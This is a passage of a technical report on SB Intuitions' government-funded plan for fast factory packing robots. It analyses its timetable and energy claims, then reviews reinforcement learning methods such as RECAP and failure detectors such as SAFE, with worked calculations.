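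SB Intuitions plans to look for such problems on the real lines and use what it finds to prepare a product, so the trials could be valuable even if they went badly. They would support a claim that the robot completes 95% of tasks in a factory only if the company measured that rate there.

### The timetable

Japan's fiscal years run from April to March, so a launch in fiscal 2029 could come as late as March 2030. NEDO's summary lists the following steps.

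| Fiscal year | Planned work |
|---|---|
| 2025 | Form the robotics team (December 2025), demonstrate difficult tasks, begin the 2,000-hour dataset |
| 2026 and 2027 | Start the GENIAC project (October 2026), collect about 10,000 hours, develop the failure-predicting model, choose hardware |
| 2028 | Run long trials on working lines, improve the model with feedback from the sites |
| 2029 | Start commercial service, at first for selected difficult tasks |
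| 2030 onwards | Add more tasks, expand across manufacturing and logistics |

The grant probably covers only the first part of this work, because SB Intuitions' summary mentions none of the extra facilities or robot designs that NEDO requires for a grant of more than a year. A standard one-year project would end around September 2027, giving the company about a year to collect the data, train the model, reach its laboratory targets and show that the system can work at OKI and NSK. The long trials in fiscal 2028 would take place after the subsidy ends and would be the first test of whether the robot can keep working for months.

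The schedule is tight for such a new team, particularly because some steps must wait for others. The engineers must choose the arms before they can finish tuning the robot's speed, and they must learn how the faster robot fails before they can set the threshold for stopping. In the meantime, they can work on the remote controls and the basic dataset. SB Intuitions had published no results from the project by early December 2026, about two months after the planned start.

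SB Intuitions' parent company, SoftBank, is an obvious first customer for the expansion into logistics. SoftBank (2026) describes a job in its own warehouses in which workers take jumbled items out of folding boxes and line them up for shrink-wrapping. As in the factory jobs, the robot would have to decide what to pick up first and how to hold it. SoftBank has not announced that it will use SB Intuitions' system for this work, but doing so could give the product a second market without a long search for buyers.

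### What SB Intuitions will publish

SB Intuitions plans to release, free of charge, the dataset it records in its laboratory copy of the factory. It will first remove core technology and sensitive information, and it will use AIRoA's data format. A common format lets other developers combine recordings from different sources without first converting joint names, units and camera timings.

The dataset could fill a gap, because two-armed recordings of cables and cushioning are probably still scarce. According to NEDO slides, AIRoA collected 80,000 hours of data in fiscal 2025 with the HSR, a one-armed mobile robot. It has since moved on to two-armed machines. AIRoA's system also depends on such contributions. Developers who use its shared models and data must give back a certain amount of their own data, which AIRoA uses to train better models.

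The company will also publish its basic algorithms for predicting failures and improving the policy, in papers or on a technical blog. It will share know-how about installing the system on real factory lines only with AIRoA and similar bodies, and will keep its deployment methods and sensitive site details secret. It has not promised to release the trained model.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable. Video of a production line can reveal an unreleased product or how much a factory makes, and OKI and NSK would probably not take part if competitors could watch. But SB Intuitions could publish the number of remote rescues per shift, the completion rate and the hours of data each line needed without exposing its partners, because these figures reveal very little about a product. They would probably help another manufacturer decide whether to try such a robot more than thousands of hours of laboratory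 recordings would.

### The energy claims

To meet the call's carbon condition, SB Intuitions claims that faster movement will halve the electricity the robots use in operation. It also expects to use less electricity for training and to reduce waste from defective products, because the robot will stop before it spoils a product. In the longer term, it hopes factories can replace several specialised machines with one robot and run at night without staff. The published summary gives no measurements, starting values or calculations for these claims.

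The claim about halving is plausible under some conditions. A robot's computers, cameras and controllers draw power for as long as it is switched on, so a shorter task reduces their share of the energy. Accelerating the arms, on the other hand, takes energy that rises with the square of their speed. If the robot covers the same path in time *t*, a simple estimate of the energy per task is

*E* = *Pt* + *k*/*t*²

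where *P* is the constant power and *k* depends on the weight of the arms and the path they follow. Suppose the constant part makes up 90% of the energy at first. If the robot does everything twice as fast, this part falls to 45% of the original total, but the energy for acceleration rises from 10% to 40%. The total is then 85%, a saving of only 15%. If the robot instead saves the same time by cutting out pauses, the acceleration part stays at 10% and the total falls to 55%. The claim therefore depends on where the robot finds its extra speed, and on how much power it draws while standing still.

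SB Intuitions seems to be comparing its future robot with a slower VLA robot, but people now do most of the jobs in the plan. A robot that replaces a person adds to the factory's electricity use unless it saves energy elsewhere by reducing waste, lighting or heating.

Running unmanned at night could provide such savings, but it would require a more reliable system than the targets describe. At one finished box a minute and a 95% completion rate, about three boxes an hour, or about 25 over an eight-hour night, would fail even after remote help. The robot would have to set these aside by itself, or someone would have to be in the building to clear them.

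## Making robots faster with reinforcement learning: the case of π*0.6

SB Intuitions has not named the reinforcement learning algorithm that it will use to speed up its robot. In its summary for NEDO, the company adds only that it hopes to keep the value function accurate when conditions around the robot change. The most similar published method is probably RECAP, which the American company Physical Intelligence introduced in November 2025. RECAP also uses a value function to improve a VLA model through practice, and Physical Intelligence tested it on two-armed robots that handled cloth and cardboard. SB Intuitions may choose a different method, so RECAP's results suggest what is possible but do not predict how the company's robot will perform.

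_π*0.6_ (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) starts from π0.6, a VLA model that the company trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many kinds of robot. The asterisk marks the version trained with RECAP. In the experiments, the model used three cameras and sent 50 commands a second to control two six-jointed arms with simple grippers.

### Scoring each attempt

Engineers first fine-tune the model on demonstrations of the task and then let the robot try it. A person labels each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, an expert watches and takes over when the robot makes a mistake, which gives the model examples of how to recover. Amin and colleagues do not expect these corrections to make the robot fast, because taking over disrupts the movement and even an expert cannot use corrections to improve something as subtle as overall pace.

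The software then gives every control step *t* a reward *r*<sub>t</sub>:

- 0 for the last step of a successful attempt;
- −*C*<sub>fail</sub>, a large penalty, for the last step of a failed attempt;
- −1 for every other step.

The sum of the rewards from step *t* to the last step *T* is the return:

*R*<sub>t</sub> = *r*<sub>t</sub> + *r*<sub>t+1</sub> + … + *r*<sub>T</sub>

A successful attempt with 100 steps left has a return of −100, so a slow success scores lower than a quick one. Imitation learning lacks this measure of time.

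The value function *V*(*o*<sub>t</sub>, ℓ) estimates the return from the sensor data *o*<sub>t</sub> and the instruction ℓ. It is a separate and smaller vision-language model. It divides the possible returns into 201 ranges, outputs a probability *p*<sub>b</sub> for each range *b*, and takes the average,

*V*(*o*<sub>t</sub>, ℓ) = Σ<sub>b</sub> *p*<sub>b</sub>*v*<sub>b</sub>,

where *v*<sub>b</sub> is the return that range *b* stands for. Training raises the probability of the range that contains the return the robot actually got. The value function thereby learns how many more steps a situation usually needs and how often it ends in failure. Amin and colleagues also rescale the values to lie between −1 and 0, because some tasks take much longer than others, but the example below leaves them in steps.

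### Finding the movements worth repeating

The return measures how well an attempt went, but does not identify which movement was responsible. Physical Intelligence's _π*0.6_ (2025), an article for general readers, gives the example of a robot that struggles to insert the filter holder into an espresso machine because it had earlier picked the holder up at a bad angle.

RECAP finds such mistakes by calculating the advantage of each movement, which measures how much better or worse things went than the value function expected:

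*A*<sub>t</sub> = (*r*<sub>t</sub> + … + *r*<sub>t+N−1</sub>) + *V*(*o*<sub>t+N</sub>, ℓ) − *V*(*o*<sub>t</sub>, ℓ)

The bracket contains the rewards over the next *N* steps. The two values are the estimates after and before those steps. When training on the robot's own attempts, Amin and colleagues set *N* to 50, so they compare the current situation with the one a second later.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot has two ways of placing a cushioning sheet. It can lay the sheet down and smooth it, which takes 300 control steps (six seconds), or fold it over the product in one movement, which takes 200 (four seconds). Both always succeed, and the robot has used each of them half the time. At the start, the value function therefore predicts −250, the average of −300 and −200. One second later, the images show which way the robot has chosen. The slow way has 250 steps left and the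 quick way 150, so the advantages of the first second's movement are:

- slow: −50 + (−250) − (−250) = −50
- quick: −50 + (−150) − (−250) = +50

During the next second of the slow way, the advantage is −50 + (−200) − (−250) = 0, because the value function's prediction already included the time needed for smoothing. The method therefore penalizes the choice of the slow way but not the careful work that followed.

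The failure penalty, *C*<sub>fail</sub>, determines how much risk the extra speed is worth. If the quick fold takes 200 steps whether or not it succeeds, and fails in a share *p* of attempts, its average step count, including the penalty, is 200 + *pC*<sub>fail</sub>. With a penalty of 1,000 steps, the quick fold is the better choice if it fails less than 10% of the time, and raising the penalty to 5,000 lowers that limit to 2%. A factory that packs expensive goods would want the higher penalty, even though it makes the robot slower.

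### Training the policy

Many reinforcement learning methods adjust the policy directly to raise its expected return. This is awkward for a model that uses flow matching, because the model does not readily provide the exact probability of a movement, which these methods need. RECAP instead turns the advantage into a label,

*I*<sub>t</sub> = 1 if *A*<sub>t</sub> > ε<sub>ℓ</sub>, and 0 otherwise,

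where ε<sub>ℓ</sub> is a threshold for the task. The model receives the label as text, either "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". Training minimises the sum of

−log π<sub>θ</sub>(*a*<sub>t</sub> | *o*<sub>t</sub>, ℓ) − α log π<sub>θ</sub>(*a*<sub>t</sub> | *I*<sub>t</sub>, *o*<sub>t</sub>, ℓ)

over all recorded moments. As in imitation learning, π<sub>θ</sub> is the policy with its adjustable numbers θ, and *a*<sub>t</sub> is the recorded movement. The first term trains the model without the label and the second with it, while α sets the balance between them. In practice, Amin and colleagues get the same effect by leaving the label out 30% of the time.

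The model therefore learns from both good and bad movements and learns to tell them apart. When the robot works, the software always gives the model the positive label, so it produces the kind of movement that went better than expected.

The threshold controls how selective this is. Amin and colleagues usually set it so that about 40% of the movements from the robot's own attempts counted as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the robot was already reliable but slow, they set it so that only about 10% did.

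The training method for π*0.6 labels every human correction as positive, whatever its advantage. This assumes that experts always make good corrections, and it could make the robot slower. If SB Intuitions trained its model on remote rescues in the same way, the robot might learn to move as cautiously as an operator working through a camera.

After each round, the engineers collect new attempts and retrain the value function and the policy. They start from the original pretrained versions each time, because repeatedly training the previous round's models can make them drift.

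### What practice achieved

Physical Intelligence tested RECAP on the following tasks. The attempts listed are the robot's practice after it had learned from demonstrations.

| Task | Time limit | Practice attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts | 200 seconds | 600, without corrections | Throughput up 50%, success above 90% |
| Fold varied laundry | 500 seconds | 450 alone, 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |
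| Make a double espresso | 200 seconds | 414 alone, 429 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |
| Fold, label and stack a cardboard box | 600 seconds | About 1,920, of which 720 with corrections | Throughput doubled, about 90% success at folding and at labelling |
| Fold one T-shirt with the collar up | 200 seconds | About 1,000 alone, 658 with corrections | 97% success |

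The varied laundry task included 11 types of clothing, but the researchers measured success on button-up shirts, one of the hardest types. It was the only main task on which the final model's success rate stayed below 90%.

Amin and colleagues compared the final model with two older models trained only by imitation, and with a version that had the same pretraining with advantage labels and the same demonstrations but no practice. The doubling on laundry and espresso is relative to this last version, so it measures what practice added.

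They also tested two established methods on the T-shirt data. PPO, which adjusts the policy directly, stayed stable only when they restricted it to very small changes, and it performed poorly. Advantage-weighted regression, which copies good movements and gives little weight to bad ones, reached a reasonable success rate but produced a slower robot. Both methods benefited from data that RECAP had collected with its improving policies.

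For SB Intuitions, the box task is the most relevant. The robot had to separate flat sheets that sometimes stuck together, fold one into a box, label it and put it in a crate. The team collected the practice data where the robot was to work. Throughput fell after the first round of practice and doubled only after the second, so a company that judged the method after one round might have given up too early. Most of the remaining failures were timeouts, which are better than damaged boxes but mean that speed was still the main weakness.

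A robot can also double its speed and still be slow. The scale on Physical Intelligence's chart for box assembly ends at 16 finished boxes an hour, or about one every four minutes. The company compared the robot with its own earlier versions, while SB Intuitions has set its target relative to a human worker.

The collar experiment was meant to show that RECAP can remove one particular mistake. In the main text, Amin and colleagues credit the result to reinforcement learning without human corrections, but their appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections for the same experiment. The success rate is impressive either way, but it is hard to tell how much of it came from practice without corrections.

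In longer runs, Physical Intelligence's robots also folded 50 items of laundry in an unfamiliar home and assembled 59 boxes for a chocolate factory. The longest espresso run lasted 13 hours according to the paper, while the company's article describes one from 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m. These runs show that the robots could keep working for hours, but the controlled tests are better evidence of how often they succeed. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) presented the work at Robotics: Science and Systems, a leading research conference, with the same headline gains.

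### Moving faster than the demonstrator

Playing the learned movements back faster changes how a cable swings. It can also make the robot fail to grasp an object, according to *KinetIQ Ascend*, the robot company Humanoid's account of its own training method. A gripper can close only so fast, so if the arm moves too quickly, it pulls away before the fingers have closed on the object.

A faster robot may also have to retry more often, and *Realtime-VLA V2* (2026) notes that these retries could erase the whole gain. The average time per success is the time per attempt divided by the success rate. A robot that takes 10 seconds per attempt and succeeds 95% of the time needs about 10.5 seconds per success. If it cut each attempt to 7 seconds but succeeded only 65% of the time, it would need about 10.8 seconds.

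One way to make a robot faster is to speed up the recordings before training. *RePace* (2026) does this for VLA models, so the robot needs no extra software to choose its speed while it works. The policies became faster in simulation and on a real robot arm, with a smaller drop in success than acceleration usually causes. *SpeedTuning* (2026) instead uses a light form of reinforcement learning to speed up a policy that already works. It needs no new demonstrations and works with many kinds of policy, which could suit a company that has not yet chosen its robot.

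Physical Intelligence itself has moved towards a lighter method. Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, freeze the large VLA model and train only two small networks. They first compress the model's internal picture of the scene into a short list of numbers. One small network, the critic, learns to estimate how promising a movement is, and a success counts for less the longer it takes. The other, the actor, adjusts the movement that the VLA model proposes, by minimising

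−*Q*(*x*, *a*) + β‖*a* − *ã*‖²

*x* is the compressed scene together with data such as joint positions, *a* is the actor's movement, *ã* is the VLA model's proposal and *Q* is the critic's estimate. The second term penalises the actor for deviating from the proposal, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Removing this term reduced performance more than any other change the team tested.

The tasks were driving a small screw, fastening a zip tie, and plugging in a charger and an Ethernet cable. They are closer to wire-harness work than laundry is. The robot practised only the most delicate part of each task, usually 5 to 20 seconds long, and became up to three times faster at it. Its success rate at driving the screw rose from 20% to 65%. Half of its Ethernet cable insertions were faster than every human demonstration. Training on human corrections alone reached a similar success rate on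 this task but gained much less speed.

If the delicate part took 20 seconds of a 60-second task, tripling its speed would only shorten the whole task to about 47 seconds. Success over the full task was also lower than in tests of the delicate part, because errors in picking up and moving the objects carried over. SB Intuitions would need to know where its robot loses time before it could tell how much this kind of training would help.

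### Tasks per hour and time between interventions

A success rate hides how often a fast robot needs help. The robot company Tommoro Robotics therefore tested its model for an hour at a time and plotted two measures against each other. Tommoro Robotics' *Habilis-β* (2026) defines them as

tasks per hour = *N* / (*T*/3600) and mean time between interventions = *T*/*K*,

where *N* is the number of completed tasks, *K* the number of times a person had to step in, and *T* the length of the run in seconds. An intervention is any event that the robot cannot get past alone, including a task that exceeds its time limit.

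Tommoro gained speed without reinforcement learning. Its software separates the demonstrations into free movement and delicate contact, then shortens mainly the free movement. In simulation, this had the following effect:

| | Original speed | Faster demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per hour | 250.5 | 572.6 |
| Success rate | 76.8% | 78.5% |
| Mean time between interventions | 72.4 seconds | 39.2 seconds |

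The success rate barely changed, but the faster robot needed help almost twice as often because it made more attempts in the same hour. If a robot makes *n* attempts an hour and a share *f* of them ends in an intervention, the mean time between interventions is 3600/(*nf*) seconds. A robot that doubles its attempts per hour must therefore halve *f* to keep a remote operator's workload the same.

RECAP roughly meets this condition on its best tasks. Suppose a robot makes ten attempts an hour and fails twice. If practice doubles its throughput to 16 successes an hour and halves its failure rate to 10%, it makes about 18 attempts and still fails nearly twice an hour. The factory gets twice the output for about the same amount of help. At SB Intuitions' targets, a robot that finished one box a minute would make about 63 attempts an hour, and the model would fail at about 13 of them without help.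 If the company later doubled the speed without lowering the failure rate, the number of failures would rise to about 25 an hour.

Tommoro also ran a real test that resembles SB Intuitions' packing work. A humanoid took one object with each hand from two crowded bins and dropped both into a box moving on a conveyor. It completed 124 tasks in an hour, with an 82.7% success rate and 137 seconds between interventions. That is about 26 interventions an hour, so an operator who needed a minute for each would spend almost half of each hour on this one robot.

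π0.5, an older Physical Intelligence model, managed only 19 tasks an hour after ordinary fine-tuning. When Tommoro trained it on the same kind of data as its own model, it reached 79. These recordings included unstructured play and long sequences in which a person repeated the job without resetting the scene. More than half of the improvement therefore came from better data, and the faster demonstrations can explain only part of the rest. The real test did not include Tommoro's model at its original speed, so it does not show what the acceleration itself cost in reliability.

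Imitation learning can be good enough for paid work if people are available to help. Physical Intelligence (2026) published an account by Ultra, a company whose robots pack online orders in customers' warehouses. One robot used π0.6 without RECAP and worked a full shift at 96.4% autonomy, with a remote team stepping in when the model had trouble. If that figure is a share of working time, people controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Ultra increased throughput further by adding its own recordings to the model's pretraining. This suggests that collecting more data still makes packing robots faster, although SB Intuitions wants to move away from that approach.

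### How much practice a new task needs

If every practice attempt had run to its time limit, the T-shirt task would have taken about 33 robot-hours, the espresso task 47, the varied laundry 102 and the box task 320, not counting the time to reset the scene. The box task's total is about 3% of the 10,000 hours of recordings that SB Intuitions plans to collect, so practice on a few tasks should fit into its project.

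Lighter methods need less training. Xu and colleagues started with one to ten hours of demonstrations, then used 400 to 1,000 attempts per task, which produced between 15 minutes and five hours of robot data. *VLA-Precision* (2026) compares several other methods. HIL-SERL, which trains a small policy with human help, takes 1 to 2.5 hours to reach near-perfect success, and ConRFT takes 45 to 90 minutes to reach an average success rate of 96.3%. RL-100 takes an average of 12.1 hours per task.

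Such figures depend heavily on the task. When Xu and colleagues tried HIL-SERL on the Ethernet cable task with the same amount of data as their own method used, it failed to learn effectively. Collecting robot data also takes much longer than the data lasts. Five minutes of data from the delicate part of the cable task took about 40 minutes of experiment.

Human work takes up much of the remaining time. In both of Physical Intelligence's methods, a person has to judge the outcome of each attempt, correct some attempts and put the objects back. For packing, someone must empty the box and flatten the cushioning, or fetch new material if the robot has torn it. If this took one minute per attempt, the 960 attempts in one round of the box experiment would require 16 hours of resetting.

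How often SB Intuitions would have to repeat the work matters more. RECAP produces a specialist model for each task, and Physical Intelligence trained its box-folding model where it would be used. If SB Intuitions practised in its laboratory and then needed another thousand attempts for each new product or factory, those attempts could cancel much of the promised saving on recordings.

RECAP also depends on the starting model, because it mostly explores small variations of what the robot already does. Amin and colleagues consider this reasonable only when the first policy already behaves sensibly. Their first policy was trained on far more data than SB Intuitions had collected when it won the grant. A weaker model would fail more often at first and might never find the faster way to do a job.

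### Wear and safety

RECAP's reward counts time and outcome, but not force. A harder push that finishes the job sooner earns a better score unless the person judging the result notices damage. That person can see a crumpled sheet but not a strained gearbox or a weakened contact inside a plug. Xu and colleagues' robot learned to insert the Ethernet connector faster by pressing and wiggling it, a technique absent from the demonstrations. This worked well in the experiment, but a harness maker would want to test the connectors afterwards.

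Engineers can also make a trained model too aggressive by exaggerating the effect of the positive label. RECAP can combine two of the directions that flow matching follows:

*u* = *u*<sub>0</sub> + β(*u*<sub>+</sub> − *u*<sub>0</sub>)

Here *u*<sub>0</sub> is the direction without the label, *u*<sub>+</sub> is the direction with the positive label, and β sets the strength of the label's effect. A β of 1 simply uses the positive label. Amin and colleagues found that high values could cause overly aggressive motions, so they relied mainly on the training threshold and used moderate values, such as 1.5 to 2.5, where they helped.

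SB Intuitions could discourage rough movements by subtracting a penalty for force or sudden acceleration from the reward at each step. It could also set hard limits in the robot's controller, which would hold even if the model had learned unexpected behavior. Either measure would give up some speed. *Realtime-VLA V2* treats smooth paths as necessary for running fast without damaging the hardware. SB Intuitions has not published a limit on force or wear.

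The danger to a person standing nearby grows faster than the arm's speed. With the same braking force, an arm moving twice as fast needs four times the distance to stop once the brakes engage, and it travels twice as far before they do. If the software takes 0.2 seconds to trigger a stop, an arm moving at half a metre a second travels 10 centimetres in that time, and one moving at a metre a second travels 20. Each gain in speed therefore leaves SB Intuitions' failure monitor less time to work.

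## Predicting a robot's failures: the case of SAFE

NEDO's summary presents SB Intuitions' failure monitor as a by-product of the reinforcement learning, because the same value function would serve both purposes. Reusing it mainly reduces the need to collect separate data. A detector usually learns from failed attempts, and collecting those on purpose wastes materials and robot time. A robot practising a task fails often anyway, and a person has already labelled those failures for the reinforcement learning.

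But a value function that works well in training may make a poor alarm. If it resembles RECAP's, its average estimate combines the time remaining with the risk of failure. With a failure penalty of 1,000 steps, an estimate of −600 could mean a safe task with 600 steps to go, or one with 100 steps to go and a 50% chance of failure. Only the risky task should trigger a stop. RECAP's value function also outputs a probability for each range of returns, so engineers could judge the risk from the probabilities of the worst ranges instead of the average. SB Intuitions has not explained which signal its monitor will use.

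A value function can also give too high an estimate in an unfamiliar situation, because training corrects its estimates only for situations in the data. If a new, glossier cushioning sheet looked like a neatly wrapped product, for example, the estimate could stay high while the sheet slid off. The monitor may therefore be least reliable in unfamiliar situations, where the policy is also more likely to fail and the factory most needs a warning.

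In *RoboValue*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) found such errors when they tested value models on 35 two-armed tasks. One model's scores closely followed the order of events in successful recordings, with a correlation of 0.94. When the researchers played the recordings forwards and then backwards, the correlation with real progress fell to 0.25, because the scores tended to keep rising while the work was being undone. The model that located errors best was off by a quarter of the recording's length on average. No model passed more than 39% of the tests that followed an error through to its outcome.

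Some models lost much more accuracy than others in new surroundings. One that had adapted to each task from a single demonstration ranked successes above failures 83% of the time in familiar surroundings and 72% in new ones. Another scored 90% in both. These models saw at most one demonstration of each task, so a value function trained on SB Intuitions' own tasks should do better.

### How SAFE scores risk

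*SAFE* (2025) presents a detector of the same name that reads the VLA model's internal signals instead of estimating value from the images. Just before a VLA model outputs a movement, its last layer holds a long list of numbers that summarise the images, the instruction and the planned movement. In simulation, these lists tended to fall in the same region whenever one of the models was failing, whatever the task. This suggested that a single detector could recognise failure on tasks it was not trained on.

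SAFE combines the numbers from each moment into one list, *e*<sub>t</sub>, and feeds it to a small neural network. The simpler of its two versions, SAFE-MLP, adds up the network's outputs over time:

*s*<sub>t</sub> = σ(*g*(*e*<sub>1</sub>)) + … + σ(*g*(*e*<sub>t</sub>))

Here *g* is the network, σ maps its output to a value between 0 and 1, and *s*<sub>t</sub> is the risk score. Training pushes the score towards zero at every step of a successful run, and towards its maximum, *t*, at every step of a failed one. The other version, SAFE-LSTM, uses a network with a memory of earlier steps and outputs a score between 0 and 1.

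The choice affects how the detector scores a robot that fumbles and then recovers. SAFE-MLP's total can never go down, so any increase from an early fumble remains until the task ends, while SAFE-LSTM's score can fall again.

Both versions need only one label per run, success or failure, so nobody has to mark when a run started to go wrong. Labelling therefore takes little work, but the detector is also trained to give high scores to the early part of a failed run, when the robot may still have been doing everything right.

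### Setting the alarm threshold

The score needs a threshold, and SAFE sets one by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past runs to limit the rate of false alarms. Engineers take a set of successful runs and calculate the average score μ<sub>t</sub> and the typical spread *S*<sub>t</sub> at each moment. For each of *n* further successful runs, they find the largest excess over the average:

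*m*<sub>i</sub> = max<sub>t</sub> (*s*<sub>i,t</sub> − μ<sub>t</sub>) / *S*<sub>t</sub>

They then sort these *n* numbers from smallest to largest and take the one at rank (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the false-alarm rate they will accept. If this number is *q*, the threshold is

δ<sub>t</sub> = μ<sub>t</sub> + *qS*<sub>t</sub>

With 99 runs and α at 5%, *q* is the 95th smallest score. The score of a new successful run under the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so it has at most a 5% chance of exceeding *q* and setting off a false alarm. The method works for any distribution of scores.

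The guarantee does not cover missed failures. A random score would satisfy it while missing about 95% of failures. The guarantee also depends on new runs resembling the old ones. When *SAFE* applied thresholds from familiar tasks to new ones, false alarms exceeded the chosen rate in three of the five test settings. Reinforcement learning could cause the same problem by changing how the robot moves, so SB Intuitions would have to reset the threshold after each round of training.

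### Results on unseen tasks

*SAFE* tested the detector in two simulators, with three VLA models and a reimplementation of one of them. In each test, the researchers trained the detector on some tasks and held out others. The table shows how often, as a percentage, a randomly chosen failed run on the held-out tasks scored higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing would give 50. LogpZO is an earlier method that measures how unusual a situation is.

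| Model and simulator | SAFE-MLP | SAFE-LSTM | LogpZO | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 73 | 72 | 53 | 69 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 80 | 84 | 83 | 85 |
| π0, LIBERO | 73 | 71 | 73 | 75 |
| π0 reimplementation, SimplerEnv | 85 | 80 | 75 | 75 |
| Average | 78 | 77 | 71 | 74 |

SAFE had the best average score, but other methods did slightly better in two settings. The best method in each of those settings generated ten possible movements at each step, which slows down a large model, while SAFE adds less than a millisecond. But simpler methods, which measure how close the model's internal numbers are to those from earlier successes and failures, also scored slightly higher than SAFE in those settings without generating extra movements.

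The real-robot test was harder. A one-armed Franka robot attempted 13 tasks, such as putting a lid on a pot and unfolding a cloth, with 30 successes and 30 failures for each. On tasks left out of training, no detector scored above 64, which is too close to guessing for a production line. *SAFE* suggests this was because the tasks were more varied and their failures had less in common.

A factory robot repeats a few tasks, so SB Intuitions can train its monitor on them. Results on familiar tasks are therefore more relevant to the company's first sites, while results on new tasks are more relevant to its promise of cheap installation elsewhere.

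### Detectors that learn from successes

SAFE needs failed runs to learn from, but several rival methods learn only from successful runs and treat large deviations from them as warnings. *FAIL-Detect*, a 2025 comparison of such methods, found that LogpZO was among the best. *SAFE* gave LogpZO both successful and failed runs, but it still did worse than SAFE on average. *VLAConf* (2026) notes that researchers had largely designed these methods for policies that perform one task, a limitation that matters less in a factory than in a home.

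FIPER, also from 2025, combines two warning signs: unfamiliar camera images and large differences among several possible movements that it generates. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) tested the second sign on real robots and compared it with a new detector, also called VLA-FAIL. This detector measures how far the model's internal numbers are from those it produces on the training data, and how much each new movement sequence differs from the unused end of the previous one. It raises an alarm if either measure is too high.

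With the π0.5 model, VLA-FAIL scored 0.81 on a block task, 0.68 on a drawer task and 0.63 on a cup task, while FIPER's movement test scored 0.60, 0.31 and 0.41. The score combines how many failures a detector catches with how many of its alarms are real, and a perfect score is 1. FIPER's test needed 32 possible movements per step and could not keep up with the robot. Seligmann and colleagues did not test the complete FIPER system, which uses another warning sign that might have narrowed the gap.

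*Progress Probes P²* (2026) comes closer to SB Intuitions' idea. It estimates task progress from π0.5's internal numbers and raises an alarm when progress departs from the expected course. It learned only from successful demonstrations and matched or beat SAFE. A company could therefore have a basic monitor before its robot had failed often enough to train a detector like SAFE.

### Value functions as alarms

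The closest published test of SB Intuitions' idea comes from Chef Robotics, an American company. In *ValueFormer*, Sa, Stulov and Bhageria (2026) trained a value function for a two-armed sandwich-making robot and used it both to improve the policy and to warn an operator. They found that one output could not do both, because policy training needs a value that changes smoothly, while an alarm needs one that jumps when a mistake begins. In one run, someone disturbed the robot and it skipped the lettuce. The smooth value barely changed, while a separate failure output rose to its maximum.

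Sa and colleagues solved this by giving the same network two outputs. They trained the failure output partly on moments when an operator had taken over from the robot, which the control station recorded automatically. As a result, the monitor flagged 95% of mistakes before the operator took over, up from 35%, with a median lead of 2.4 seconds.

The 95% figure is impressive, but the monitor can be ahead of the operator and still alert after the mistake. Sa and colleagues acknowledge that its predictions lag the true failure by several seconds, roughly half of the eight seconds of history it reads. The false-alarm rate is also hard to apply to a factory. Sa and colleagues allowed 5% of readings during normal work to be false, and the monitor took two readings a second, so a one-minute task would contain about six false readings. They counted only alerts that lasted for several readings, but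 did not report how many successful tasks the monitor would have stopped.

*Remember What Changes the Odds* (2026) reports that two value functions detected all 42 periods of failure in 87 recordings of a two-armed robot. Their signal included a penalty that people had already attached to the failures, and this penalty would not be available while a robot was working. The result is therefore weak evidence that the functions could detect failures as they happen.

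A separate monitor needs very little computation. SAFE trains in under a minute and ValueFormer in about three minutes. SB Intuitions would therefore save a lot by reusing the data from practice, but almost nothing by using a single output for both jobs. This favours the dedicated failure model that SB Intuitions described in its September announcement.

### Warning before the failure

Most tests of failure detectors do not check whether the alarm came in time. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore counted an alarm as a success only if it came no later than the mistake. They trained their detector, VLA-TuG, on the part of each failed run before the mistake, so that it would learn the signs of a coming failure instead of its aftermath.

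The table gives the share of failures caught in time, averaged over all false-alarm rates up to 40%. A detector that raised alarms at random would score about 20% or less.

| Test | VLA-TuG | SAFE-LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, familiar tasks (π0.5) | 75 | 76 |
| Simulation, new type of skill | 39 | 30 |
| Real robot, familiar tasks | 48 | 45 |
| Real robot, new task | 26 | 25 |

VLA-TuG is clearly better than SAFE at predicting failures on new skills in simulation, but the two are almost equal on a real robot. Even on familiar tasks, each caught fewer than half of the real robot's failures in time. SB Intuitions needs to catch 83% if operators rescue nine out of ten stopped tasks.

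VLA-TuG also sets limits on missed failures and false alarms, and provides no threshold if the data cannot support those limits. It withheld a threshold in 4 to 7 of 14 simulated tests, depending on the limits. A factory would benefit from learning before installation that the data are inadequate. But the false-alarm limits in these tests ranged from 10% to 50%, which is very loose for a production line.

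### A thousand cycles

To illustrate how good the monitor has to be, suppose a robot starts 1,000 packing cycles, of which 200 would fail without help. The monitor catches 180 of these failures in time but also stops 40 of the 800 cycles that would have succeeded. Operators complete 90% of the 220 stopped cycles.

- The robot completes 760 good cycles without a stop.
- Operators complete 198 of the stopped cycles.
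- Together they complete 958 cycles, or 95.8%.

The 42 lost cycles consist of 20 failures that the detector missed and 22 stopped cycles that the operators could not complete. In general, if the detector catches *D* failures and wrongly stops *F* good cycles, the number completed is

(800 − *F*) + 0.9(*D* + *F*) = 800 + 0.9*D* − 0.1*F*

One missed failure therefore reduces the number of completed cycles as much as nine false alarms do. This assumes that operators also spoil one in ten of the good cycles they handle. If they spoiled none, the total would rise to 962.

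| Failures caught in time, of 200 | Good cycles stopped, of 800 | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | 40 | 95.8% |
| 172 | 40 | 95.1% |
| 160 | 40 | 94.0% |
| 180 | 120 | 95.0% |
| 180 | 212 | 94.1% |
| 114 | 100 | 89.3% |

With 40 false stops, the system misses its 95% target if the detector catches fewer than 172 failures (86%). If the detector catches 180, the system can make up to 120 false stops and still meet the target. Lowering the threshold to catch more failures therefore often raises the completion rate despite the extra false stops, but it also adds waiting time and work for operators.

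The row with 212 false stops uses a false-alarm rate measured in *RESCUE*. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) built a detector like SAFE and set it for 5% false alarms, but its rate on new tasks in simulation was 26.5%. At that rate, SB Intuitions would miss its target even if the detector still caught 90% of failures.

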